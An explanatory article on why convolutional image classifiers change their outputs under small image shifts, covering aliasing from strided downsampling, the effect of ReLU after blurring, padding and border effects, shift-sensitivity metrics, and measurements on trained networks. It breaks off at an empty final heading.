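# Why small image shifts change the output of convolutional networks, and what augmentation and other remedies achieve

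## Shifts, convolutional networks and how sensitivity is measured

A convolutional neural network (CNN) labels an image by applying small filters at every position. It learns the filters' values from labelled examples. Most CNNs in ordinary use do not reliably recognise an object wherever it sits in the frame. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) describes the belief that they do as still widespread, and it seems a natural one because the same filters run everywhere. A shift, or translation, moves the content of an image horizontally or vertically by a stated number of pixels and changes nothing else. A one-pixel shift is invisible to a human viewer, yet it changed the label in up to 30% of cases in the tests reported in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*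 (Azulay and Weiss, 2018).

### One small image on its way through a network

In a made-up example, the input is a black image of 6 × 6 pixels, all with value 0 except for a bright square of four pixels with value 1, in rows 3 and 4 and columns 3 and 4. The first operation is a convolution. Its filter here has only two weights, −1 and +1, so it subtracts from each pixel the value of its left neighbour. Pixels in the first column have no left neighbour, so the network uses a zero instead, which is called zero padding. The output is another 6 × 6 grid, called a feature map. It holds +1 at the two pixels on the left edge of the square, −1 at the two pixels just past its right edge, and 0 elsewhere. The network then applies a nonlinearity, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves two 1s, in rows 3 and 4 of column 3. A real layer has many filters, each producing its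 own map, and the filters of the next layer take all these maps as input.

Pooling then summarises small windows of the map. Max-pooling with 2 × 2 windows keeps the largest of the four numbers in each window. The stride is the distance from one window to the next. With a stride of 2, the windows do not overlap and the 6 × 6 map shrinks to 3 × 3, a reduction called downsampling. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) divides max-pooling into two operations: a maximum computed at every position, then a subsampling step that keeps only every s-th position, where s is the stride. Many newer networks instead use strided convolution, which subsamples the result of a convolution in the same way. Downsampling saves computation and lets later filters cover a larger part of the image.

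In the example, both 1s fall into the same window, so the pooled map has a single 1 and eight 0s. Global average pooling then replaces the map with its mean, 1/9. The final classifier is usually a linear layer, which multiplies the mean of each map by a learned weight and adds up a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the network picks the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are two classes, "bar", which scores nine times the mean, and "square", which always scores 1.5. The image scores 1 for "bar" and 1.5 for "square", so the network correctly answers "square".

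If the bright square moves down by one pixel, the two 1s move with it to rows 4 and 5, which belong to different windows. The pooled map now has two 1s, so the mean doubles to 2/9, "bar" scores 2, and the answer is wrong. If the square moves down one more pixel, both 1s share a window again and the answer is right. Without the pooling step, the mean over the full map would have been 2/36 at all three positions. The error comes from aliasing, which happens when a map is downsampled to a grid too coarse for its detail.

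Some older networks, such as VGG, a 2014 design still in use, flatten the last feature maps into one list of numbers and feed it to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. When a feature moves, it is therefore multiplied by different weights, which Alabau-Bosque and colleagues consider a main source of sensitivity to shifts.

### Equivariance and invariance

Write x for an image, τ for a shift, and f and g for functions computed by parts of a network. Then f is equivariant to shifts if

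f(τ(x)) = τ(f(x)),

so that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, and g is invariant to shifts if

g(τ(x)) = g(x),

so that shifting the input leaves the output as it was. The convolution in the example is equivariant, since its two 1s travelled with the square. Averaging over a whole map is invariant, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

The two properties fit together. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, write the argument in one line:

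g(f(τ(x))) = g(τ(f(x))) = g(f(x)).

If everything up to the last feature map is equivariant and everything after it is invariant, the whole network is invariant. Azulay and Weiss conclude that, image borders aside, a network with stride 1 throughout and global pooling at the end gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, whether or not it saw anything similar in training.

A classifier needs invariance to shifts because a label carries no information about position. A photograph of an otter still shows an otter after the camera has turned slightly. The inner layers, however, need to preserve information about position, since later filters combine parts by their arrangement. Invariance also matters for security. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports a match, which requires no knowledge of the network.

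Downsampling complicates the definition of equivariance. With a stride of 2, shifting the input by two pixels should shift the output by one, but shifting the input by one pixel should shift the output by half a pixel, which is not a position on the output grid. Zhang enlarges each feature map to the size of the input before comparing, and uses the terms periodic-N equivariance and invariance when the equation holds only for shifts by multiples of N pixels. The 6 × 6 example is periodic with N = 2. Michaeli and colleagues instead treat a feature map as samples of an underlying continuous signal, which can move by any distance.

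### The original expectation

Before the name "convolutional network" existed, researchers already hoped that a layered network of this kind would ignore position. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network with alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells, modelled on findings about the visual cortex of animals. The S-cells form planes in which every cell has the same incoming connections, shifted to a different position, which is now called a convolution. Each C-cell takes input from a small group of S-cells in one plane and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does, much as max-pooling would. If a pattern moves a little, a neighbouring S-cell responds instead, and the C-cell continues to respond.

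The planes also become sparser with depth. In Fukushima's simulation they went from 16 × 16 cells in the first S-layer to 10 × 10 in the first C-layer, and in the last layer each plane had one C-cell, whose input region covered the entire image. Fukushima showed this network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, and reported that the response of the last layer "is not affected by the pattern's position at all". He had moved the digits to random positions during training, but he expected the invariance to come from the network's structure, and he wrote in a footnote that the training patterns might as well stay in one place, which generally makes learning easier.

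The test was small, using line-drawn digits on a 16 × 16 grid. With ten digits, Fukushima's network still learned to tell them apart, but small changes in its settings then mattered a great deal. Azulay and Weiss nevertheless trace the choice of convolution and pooling in modern CNNs to this motivation.

### Random crops in training

The way these networks are trained is a second reason to expect invariance. Translation augmentation means showing a network randomly shifted or cropped copies of its training images, always with the original label. Most of the research uses ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A common recipe resizes each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, then cuts out a 224 × 224 window at a new random position each time the photograph is used in training. The window can sit at 33 positions horizontally and 33 vertically, which makes 1,089 different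 crops. Testing usually uses the central crop.

Azulay and Weiss describe a second recipe, in which the program chooses both the size and the position of the window at random and then resizes the content to 224 × 224, so the object's scale changes along with its position. With either recipe, the network trains on the same object at many positions, but far from all of them. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, trained their models for 400 passes through ImageNet. At one crop per pass, this would cover at most 37% of the 1,089 positions for any one photograph.

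Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns in the training set or similar ones. A classifier's structure can make it fully invariant, for example if it uses only the power spectrum of an image (the strength of each spatial frequency, without its location). Augmentation alone guarantees at most partial invariance.

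### Four ways to move an image

Shifting an image leaves a gap at one edge, which researchers handle in several ways. The table shows a rightward shift of a row of four pixels with the values 3, 9, 5 and 2. The row is cropped from a wider photograph, in which the pixel to the left of the 3 has the value 7.

| Kind of shift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, one pixel | 3, 9, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 9, 5 |
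| Crop, one pixel | 3, 9, 5, 2 | 7, 3, 9, 5 |
| Fractional, half a pixel | 3, 9, 5, 2 | 5, 6, 7, 3.5 |
| In a blank frame, one pixel | 0, 0, 3, 9, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 3, 9, 5, 2, 0 |

In a circular shift, pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. No camera produces such a shift, and the wrapped strip can leave a visible seam. But the shift loses no information, so Zhang argues that any change in the features in his tests on small images must come from the network itself.

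A crop shift moves the window over a larger picture, so one strip of pixels disappears and a new one enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, call such shifts "realistic" because the same thing happens when a camera turns by a small angle. Other papers use the term "standard shift". The images before and after the shift differ slightly in content, and *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) notes that perfect agreement between the network's outputs for them therefore can't be guaranteed.

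Fractional shifts matter because camera movement can shift an image by any fraction of a pixel. Computing such a shift requires interpolation between pixel values. In the table, each new value is the mean of a pixel and its left neighbour, the one-dimensional form of bilinear interpolation. Michaeli and colleagues use ideal interpolation in their definition. They take the one smooth signal that passes through all pixel values and contains no detail finer than the grid can represent, shift it, and sample it again at the grid points. The two methods give different pixel values, and a network that is stable under one may be less stable under the other. Resizing can also introduce fractional shifts unnoticed. When software shrinks a window of 448 pixels to 224, a one-pixel shift in the photograph becomes a half-pixel shift in the network's input.

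In the blank-frame test, Azulay and Weiss shrank each image until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black 224 × 224 background and moved it by one pixel. The shift cuts off no part of the picture, but few training photographs look like a small picture on a black background, so the unusual input may contribute to a failure as well as the shift. To check whether the black border mattered, they repeated the test with the background filled in from nearby pixel values.

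### Counting changed answers

Let f(I) be the network's output for image I, let T(I, Δ) be the image shifted by Δ, and let 1{…} equal 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Consistency is the share of cases in which a randomly chosen shift leaves the output unchanged:

C = average over I and Δ of 1{f(T(I, Δ)) = f(I)}.

When the output is the top predicted class, the flip rate is the rest, F = 1 − C. Worst-case shift robustness is the share of images whose output no shift in the allowed set can change:

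W = average over I of the minimum over Δ of 1{f(T(I, Δ)) = f(I)}.

These formulas come from Shifman and Weiss, who call the last quantity adversarial robustness because it corresponds to an opponent who can try every allowed shift and keep the most damaging one. W can never exceed C. Zhang defines consistency slightly differently. He draws two random shifts of the same image and checks whether the answers agree, so the unshifted image has no special role.

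A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. An image can stay in place or move one pixel in any of eight directions, which gives nine positions. The network classifies the image as "cat" at eight of them and as "dog" at the ninth. The measured sensitivity depends on which position gives "dog".

| Measure for this one image | "Dog" at a shifted position | "Dog" at the unshifted position |
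|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the unshifted image | 7/8 = 87.5% | 0% |
| Flip rate | 12.5% | 100% |
| Agreement of two random positions | 65/81 ≈ 80% | 65/81 ≈ 80% |
| Worst-case shift robustness | 0% | 0% |

The third row follows Zhang's definition. Two independent draws agree if both give "cat" or both give "dog", which happens with probability (8/9)² + (1/9)² = 65/81.

Consistency and worst-case robustness can differ just as much over a whole test set. If 1,000 images all behave like the one in the left column, consistency is 87.5% and worst-case robustness is zero. If instead the output never changes for 875 images and changes at every shift for the other 125, both measures are 87.5%. Consistency alone therefore doesn't distinguish a network that is slightly unreliable on every image from one that changes its output at every shift on an eighth of them.

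The results also depend on which shifts are allowed. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling* draws both offsets from 0 to 32 pixels, *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) uses diagonal shifts of 1 to 64 pixels, and the mean flip rate in *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) covers distances of 1 to 8 pixels. Enlarging the set can lower worst-case robustness but cannot raise it, while consistency may rise or fall. Percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same shifts.

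Measuring sensitivity also requires choosing which output to compare. The predicted label is a coarse measure, because the probabilities behind it can change widely without changing the label, or the label can change because two classes were nearly tied. Azulay and Weiss therefore also report the average absolute change in the probability of the top class. Shifman and Weiss use a much stricter test than comparing labels. They take the list of numbers from which the classifier works, use it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and count a change whenever shifting the image leads to a different match.

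None of the three formulas uses the true label, so a network that answered "dog" to every photograph would score 100% on consistency and on worst-case robustness while misclassifying nearly all of ImageNet. Real networks can also be consistently wrong, though less often. Michaeli and Soudry tested a small image classifier, a transformer with convolutional layers, that they had modified to ignore circular shifts by whole pixels. Its consistency under such shifts was 100% and its accuracy was 68.4%, so it gave nearly a third of the images the same wrong label at every shift. The unmodified version was more accurate, at 70.4%, but its consistency was 83.7%. They also report adversarial accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly at every allowed shift. With shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, this stayed at 68.4% for the modified version and fell to 50.9% for the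 unmodified one.

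## Mathematical analysis: how downsampling, nonlinearities and image borders break invariance

The failure in the 6 × 6 example also appears in a row of eight numbers. Zhang applies max-pooling with a window size and stride of 2 to the signal [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1], which gives [0, 1, 0, 1]. He then shifts the signal by one position, so every window contains one 0 and one 1, and the output becomes [1, 1, 1, 1]. Global average pooling gives 1/2 for the first output and 1 for the second.

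At a stride of 1, with the two ends of the signal joined, the maximum gives [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1], and this row shifts with the input. Counting from 0, the even positions hold 0, 1, 0, 1 and the odd positions hold 1, 1, 1, 1. The network always keeps the even positions, so shifting the input by one position changes the kept values from 0, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 1.

*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same argument with a ramp, whose n-th value is n. Pooling yields 1, 3, 5 and so on, and after a one-step shift it yields 2, 4, 6 and so on. Neither list is a shifted copy of the other, so equivariance fails here too. But both lists are samples of the same straight line, and averaging neighbours in the first gives the second. With Zhang's signal, no calculation recovers [0, 1, 0, 1] from [1, 1, 1, 1]. The sampling theorem explains why shifting loses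 information in Zhang's signal but not in the ramp.

### Which shifts are exact

Long before modern CNNs, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) studied this problem in wavelet transforms in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*. These transforms measure how strongly a signal matches small wave patterns of several widths at many positions, and they also subsample. The researchers chose an input that matched one pattern perfectly, so the transform had only one non-zero number. When they shifted the input by one sample, its energy spread over many numbers and across patterns of different widths. They wrote that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance" from convolution and subsampling. The output moves as a whole only if the shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system.

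The strides of a CNN's layers multiply. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) count five downsampling layers in the ImageNet classifiers of the ResNet and MobileNet families, each with a stride of 2, for a total stride of 2⁵ = 32. Exact equivariance survives only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 32, which is true of 1 in 32 × 32 = 1,024 shifts, or about 0.1%. Every nonzero shift of less than 32 pixels in both directions breaks it. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, which would leave 1 shift in 3,600.

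Zhang observed this pattern in a small VGG network with five pooling layers. The feature maps moved exactly with the image up to the first subsampling step. After that, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further pooling layer doubled that number.

### The sampling theorem and aliasing

Any row of pixel values is a sum of waves, from slow ones that span the whole image to the fastest one, which alternates from each pixel to the next. By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if its fastest wave has more than two samples per cycle, a threshold called the Nyquist limit. A stride of 2 keeps only every second value, so each wave needs more than four of the original pixels per cycle for the retained values to identify it.

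A wave that repeats every three pixels breaks the rule. Its values are 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½, and taking every second one gives 1, −½, −½. A wave that repeats every six pixels has the values 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½, and taking every second one also gives 1, −½, −½. After downsampling, the fast wave looks the same as the slow one, which is called aliasing. Zhang compares it to film scenes in which a wheel appears to spin backwards because the camera takes too few pictures per turn. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) derives measures of how much aliasing a given strided convolution produces.

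Global pooling needs only the sum of a map, and for the sum the calculation is short. The Fourier transform of a row x(n) is

X(ω) = sum over n of x(n) · e^(−iωn),

where ω is the frequency in radians per pixel. Two of its values have a simple meaning. X(0) is the sum of the row. X(π) is the alternating sum, x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − …, and measures the wave that flips at every pixel.

A stride of 2 can keep either the even positions, y₀(n) = x(2n), or the odd ones, y₁(n) = x(2n − 1). These are the two polyphase components of the row. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, write their transforms as

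Y₀(ω) = [X(ω/2) + X(ω/2 + π)] / 2

Y₁(ω) = [X(ω/2) − X(ω/2 + π)] · e^(−iω/2) / 2.

The terms with ω/2 + π are the aliased ones. They carry the fast waves, which now sit on top of the slow waves. Setting ω to 0 gives the two sums:

Y₀(0) = [X(0) + X(π)] / 2

Y₁(0) = [X(0) − X(π)] / 2.

The sums of y₀ (the even-indexed values, counting from 0) and y₁ (the odd-indexed values) differ by X(π), the alternating sum of the row. A standard network always keeps y₀, and a one-pixel shift puts y₁ in its place, so the pooled value changes whenever X(π) is not zero. In a row of N values, y₀ and y₁ have N/2 values each, so their means differ by 2X(π)/N. In Zhang's example, the row [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1] has the sum 6 and the alternating sum −2. The sum of y₀ = [0, 1, 0, 1] is therefore (6 − 2)/2 = 2, and the sum of y₁ = [1, 1, 1, 1] is (6 + 2)/2 = 4.

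Chaman and Dokmanić state without qualification that the two sums are unequal, but they are equal if X(π) is zero. For example, the wave with a period of three aliases, yet over six pixels its values at even positions and its values at odd positions both add up to 0. In two dimensions, a stride of 2 gives four polyphase components, and all four sums agree only if the map has no component of three patterns: one-pixel vertical stripes, one-pixel horizontal stripes and a one-pixel checkerboard.

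### Shiftable maps

Simoncelli and colleagues proposed a weaker property, shiftability, that a system with subsampling can still have. A subsampled map is shiftable if the values between the grid points can be computed from the values on the grid. The samples then contain the same information wherever the grid starts. According to the sampling theorem, this holds for shifts in position exactly when the map before subsampling contains no frequencies above the Nyquist limit of the new grid.

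Azulay and Weiss brought the idea to CNNs. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, computed at every position, and let xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. The response is shiftable if, for every x,

r(x) = sum over i of B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation function. They then prove that global pooling over the retained positions is invariant. Adding up both sides over all x and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

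sum over x of r(x) = sum over i of [ r(xᵢ) · sum over x of B(x − xᵢ) ] = K · sum over i of r(xᵢ).

Here K is the total of B over all positions. If the map has no borders, moving B to a different grid point does not change its total, so K is the same for every i. The left-hand side is the sum over the full map. A shift only moves the map, so this sum stays the same. The sum over the retained positions equals the full sum divided by K, so it stays the same too.

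Individual values may still change. Azulay and Weiss describe a detector for some part of an object that responds only when the part is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of 2, the map contains a response only if the part lies on an even pixel. If a detector responds at several neighbouring positions instead, the retained values still depend on whether the part lies on an even or odd pixel, but their sum can remain constant. The proof also covers images whose parts move by different amounts, as long as each feature and the area it depends on stay within a single moving part.

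In a purely linear network, blurring would therefore solve the problem. A blur averages each value with its neighbours, which weakens high frequencies, and linear operations can't restore a frequency that the blur has removed. Azulay and Weiss note that a single blur of the input image would suffice if it were strong enough for the network's total stride.

### Why ReLU undoes the blur

CNNs are not linear, and Azulay and Weiss construct a small counterexample. The input is an impulse, a single 1 among zeros. They blur it with the weights [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], keep every second value, subtract 5 and apply a ReLU. In the second column below, the impulse is one pixel further to the left.

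| Step | Impulse at position 4 | Impulse at position 3 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| ReLU(x − 5) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 |

Azulay and Weiss print 6 where the last row has 1, and give 6 as the sum. The correct value is 1, because ReLU(6 − 5) = 1. This makes the gap smaller than in their version, but the conclusion still holds because the sums were equal before the ReLU and are unequal after it.

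The blur leaves some waves above the new Nyquist limit, so the blurred map is not perfectly shiftable. However, it removes the alternating component completely, since 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0, and by the polyphase formulas this is the only condition for equal sums.

ReLU acts on each value separately, so applying it before the subsampling instead of after gives the same result and makes the failure easier to follow. Applying ReLU(x − 5) to the full blurred row 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is the original impulse. The threshold cuts off everything except the peak, which restores the fast waves that the blur had removed. The subsampling then either keeps the impulse or misses it.

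A second blur after the ReLU does not restore invariance. In the example, it would act on 0, 0, 0, 0 in one case and on 0, 1, 0, 0 in the other, and no blur makes their sums, 0 and 1, equal. The supplement to *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* explains the general reason, which is that a blur on the downsampled map corresponds to a blur with gaps on the full-resolution map, and such a filter no longer removes the high frequencies.

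A better blur does not help either. Azulay and Weiss repeat the test with an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every frequency above the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. For one position of the impulse, the retained values are a single 1 among zeros. For the other, the two largest are both 2/π, about 0.64, with smaller positive and negative values on either side. Both sets of values sum to 1, but after 0.8 is subtracted from each value and a ReLU is applied, the first set sums to 0.2 and the second to 0.

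Impulses are an extreme case, and smoother signals are affected less. The same supplement analyzes a cosine wave that is slow enough to need no blur. If one cycle spans N pixels, the outputs of a stride of 2 followed by an ordinary ReLU sum to cot(2π/N) before a one-pixel shift and 1/sin(2π/N) after it. The derivation assumes that N is a multiple of 8 and larger than 12. With N = 16, the sums are 2.41 and 2.61, a difference of 8%, partly because the ReLU passes three positive values before the shift and four after it. With N = 64, the difference falls to 0.5%.

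In the cosine example, a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a half-pixel shift of the small map, and the ReLU is not equivariant to that half-pixel shift. The same happens in a network with a stride of 1 throughout if the image itself moves by half a pixel, so such a network is protected only against whole-pixel shifts. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) shows something similar for normalization layers, which rescale feature maps. If such a layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, it is equivariant to all translations if and only if it does not alias. Image generators have the same weakness. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) lists nonlinearities, resampling and self-attention among the operations in these models that are not shift-equivariant.

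Blur layers before each stride can therefore reduce the effect of a shift, but they don't guarantee that it disappears. A guarantee requires changing either the nonlinearity, for example to a polynomial activation, or the sampling, for example to a grid that adapts to the image.

### Borders and padding

Even with a stride of 1 and whole-pixel shifts, invariance can fail because images have edges. For example, a filter might replace each pixel in a row of five with its right-hand neighbour, using zero for the missing neighbour at the right end. If only the last pixel is bright, the output is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. If only the first pixel is bright, the output is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, because the copy would land to the left of the row, where there is no output. Global max-pooling then gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the pooled output depends on which end the bright pixel is at.

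*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* demonstrates this with a single convolutional layer that has one 5 × 5 filter, zero padding and a stride of 1, followed by ReLU and global max-pooling. The network learned to tell without error whether a picture patch lies at the top left or the bottom right of the image, a task on which an invariant network could only guess. The trained network can locate the patch because pixels near an edge are not multiplied by all the filter's weights. A corner pixel is multiplied by 9 of the 25 weights with zero padding, and by only 1 without padding, when the filter stays entirely inside the image.

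A second experiment in the same paper tests whether networks use this information when the task does not require it. Each image shows one red and one green block, both 4 × 4 pixels, on a black background of 32 × 32 pixels. A network with four convolutional layers has to decide which colour is on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left are near the top and pairs with green on the left are near the bottom, so the answer can also be worked out from the pair's vertical position. One test set keeps this arrangement and another reverses it.

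| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output as large as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wide zero padding, so that every pixel meets every weight | 89.7% | 89.7% |

On the reversed set, the network with ordinary zero padding scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had learned where the blocks were instead of how they were arranged. With circular or wide padding, the blocks' height in the image made no difference. However, the training images made position an easy clue, so the test shows that a network can use position but not whether networks trained on ordinary photographs do.

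*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) tested an ordinary classifier, VGG16, for position information. The study kept VGG16's ImageNet-trained weights fixed and trained one small extra layer to turn its feature maps into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. This target was the same for every photograph, so the photograph's content gave no help. The rank correlation between output and target, where 1 is a perfect match in order, was 0.742 with the feature maps as input and 0.012 with the photograph itself. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered the first figure to 0.381. However, VGG16 had learned its weights with padding in place, so removing it also disturbs the features in other ways, which weakens this last comparison.

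Islam and colleagues conclude that padding is a source of position information, while the test with coloured blocks found the strongest dependence on position without padding. These results are compatible. Without padding, a uniformly grey image produces uniform feature maps, which don't show where the edges are. But fewer weights are applied to an object near the edge than to one in the middle, so its pooled response can still depend on its position. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), again found that zero padding leads CNNs to encode position, and that this can help or hurt depending on the task. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) argues that most models trained with fixed padding probably contain units that respond to the padding. According to that paper, developers keep zero padding because it gives better scores when the training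 and test images come from the same source.

Alsallakh and colleagues traced a traffic-light detector's errors to the zero padding at the image borders. The detector gave a light a high score in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the scene had shifted only slightly up or down. When they fed it an entirely black image, its feature maps showed bands of raised and lowered activity that grew from the padded edges layer by layer. One band biased the detector towards "background" across a strip near the top of the image. In one scene, a clearly visible light in this strip scored 7%, and moving the scene up or down restored a high score. When they replaced the zeros with mirrored copies of the edge pixels, the score became nearly the same everywhere, apart from small periodic variations.

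Stride also makes the padding lopsided. A map 224 columns wide with one column of zeros on each side has 226 columns. If windows three columns wide move in steps of two from column 1, the last window ends at column 225, so the network never uses the zeros on the right. With the same padding, a map 225 columns wide lets the network use the zeros on both sides. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five ImageNet classifiers on 225 × 225 inputs instead of the usual 224 × 224, adding no image content, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

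Border effects also reach far into the image. A changed edge column affects one more column with each 3 × 3 layer, and after downsampling each column covers many pixels. At a total stride of 32, a 224 × 224 image is reduced to a 7 × 7 map, and 24 of its 49 cells lie on the edge. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, a ResNet-18 could still distinguish the top-left position from the bottom-right when a black border 128 pixels wide surrounded the canvas. Effects with that reach could cover an entire 224 × 224 image, because none of its pixels is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

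Shifting a crop also changes the pixels at the image border. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that this difference spreads inward with every layer, so even a network without downsampling eventually loses invariance. They avoid this by combining circular shifts with circular padding, so the network processes the image as if it had no edges.

### From a missing guarantee to a changed answer

This mathematics does not give a flip rate. At a total stride of 32, exact equivariance fails for 1,023 of 1,024 shifts, but the label changes only if the shift disturbs the class scores by more than the top class's lead. The size of the disturbance and the lead both depend on the photograph and the trained weights. In the impulse example, the ReLU that subtracts 5 turns two equal sums into 0 and 1, while a ReLU that subtracts nothing leaves both sums at 8, and training determines which one a network has.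 Azulay and Weiss add that training on random crops could in principle lead a network to learn filters that pass mostly slow waves, which would make it nearly invariant without changing its architecture. Whether this happens in practice has to be measured.

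## Measurements on trained networks: how often a one-pixel shift changes the output

In practice, training on random crops does not make ordinary networks invariant to a one-pixel shift. Azulay and Weiss tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the networks had not seen in training. They took pretrained networks, including VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, from the Keras and PyTorch libraries and changed each photograph by one pixel in four ways.

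The crop test cuts out a window of random size and position, as in training, then cuts out a window of the same size one pixel further along. It resizes both crops to the network's input size. Two more tests are versions of the blank-frame test, one with a black background (the black-frame test) and one with a filled-in background. The last test keeps the small picture in place and changes its size by one pixel.

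In the final version of the paper, from 2019, the top predicted class changed for about 5 to 14% of images in the crop test, depending on the network, and for about 11 to 29% in the black-frame test.

### Where the figure of 30% comes from

The often-quoted rate of 30% is the upper end of the black-frame results and holds only for small pictures. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture, a one-pixel change altered the same networks' predictions about 30% of the time at sizes near 100 pixels and about 10% of the time near 220, where the picture almost fills the frame. They attribute the difference to familiarity, since a picture that fills the frame looks more like the training images.

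The first version of the paper, from 2018, reports a similar number for a different measurement. It moved 200 embedded photographs vertically, one pixel at a time, and checked after each step whether the correct class was among the network's top five. For about 28% of the photographs, at least one step moved the correct class into or out of the top five. Because one such step is enough for a photograph to count, this figure resembles a worst-case measure and is a poor guide to how often a single random shift makes the output worse.

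For a camera that turns slightly, the crop rate of 5 to 14% is the better guide.

### Are the test images too artificial?

The networks classify small pictures in a larger frame poorly even without a shift. In the 2018 version, Azulay and Weiss shrank photographs to half their size and placed them at random positions in a larger frame. The networks' accuracy fell below 50%, against 72 to 80% on ordinary test images, while people recognised the objects as well as before. Some of the output changes in the black-frame test therefore come from networks that already classified the input poorly.

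The crop test avoids this problem because its images are made the same way as the training images. Its weakness is that a strip of pixels changes at the edge, though in an unresized crop 224 pixels wide this strip is only one column, or 0.4% of the image. That column is unlikely to determine what the photograph shows, but one could still argue that the two inputs are different pictures. The black-frame test avoids this objection because it cuts nothing off. Both tests produce flips, so neither an unnatural frame nor a lost strip of pixels can explain all of them.

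Azulay and Weiss also ran InceptionResNetV2 on consecutive frames of a BBC film in which a polar bear barely moves. The network's score for the correct class jumped between frames that look the same to a viewer. The footage is natural, but it is a single clip they chose as an illustration, and the bear changes posture as well as position.

### Sensitivity rises with depth

To find where in a network the sensitivity arises, Azulay and Weiss summed all values in a randomly chosen feature map and counted how often the sum changed by more than 20% of its mean as the image moved. In a network that obeyed the sampling theorem, the count would be zero at every layer. In ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, it grew towards the deeper layers. This measurement used only ten images. The final version of the paper adds a readout experiment, in which images are classified from the features at different depths.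 Sensitivity to a one-pixel change also rises with depth in that experiment.

As expected, VGG16, with 16 layers, changed its output less often in the 2018 tests than the deeper and more accurate ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2. Azulay and Weiss point to pooling as an explanation, because it slightly blurs a feature map before the stride subsamples it. VGG16 has five pooling operations in its 16 layers, ResNet50 has one in 50, and InceptionResNetV2 has five in 134.

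This fits the theory but does not establish the cause. Deeper layers have a larger total stride, come after more ReLUs and have more cells influenced by the image border, so every mechanism in the mathematical analysis should make sensitivity grow with depth. The three networks also differ in input size, final layers and much else besides pooling.

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, cut 200 objects out of photographs, pasted each onto a white background of 224 × 224 pixels, and moved it to every possible position in one-pixel steps. An object scaled to 75 × 75 pixels has 150 × 150 = 22,500 positions. At each position they compared the network's features with those for the same object at a reference position, such as the centre. In AlexNet (an early CNN), ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the similarity rose and fell at fixed intervals as the object moved,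 forming a regular grid when mapped. A stride would produce this pattern, whereas the effect of a learned preference for the centre of the image should vary smoothly.

In the same maps, features unexpectedly changed less when an object moved sideways than when it moved up or down. Lee and colleagues suspected that the common practice of mirroring training images left to right was the cause, but they found no difference when they briefly trained AlexNet with and without it. The training photographs and the architecture remained as possible explanations. Measuring a trained network's flip rate cannot separate the effects of its architecture, data and training recipe. Separating them requires comparing networks that differ in only one of these.

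### Larger models and realistic shifts

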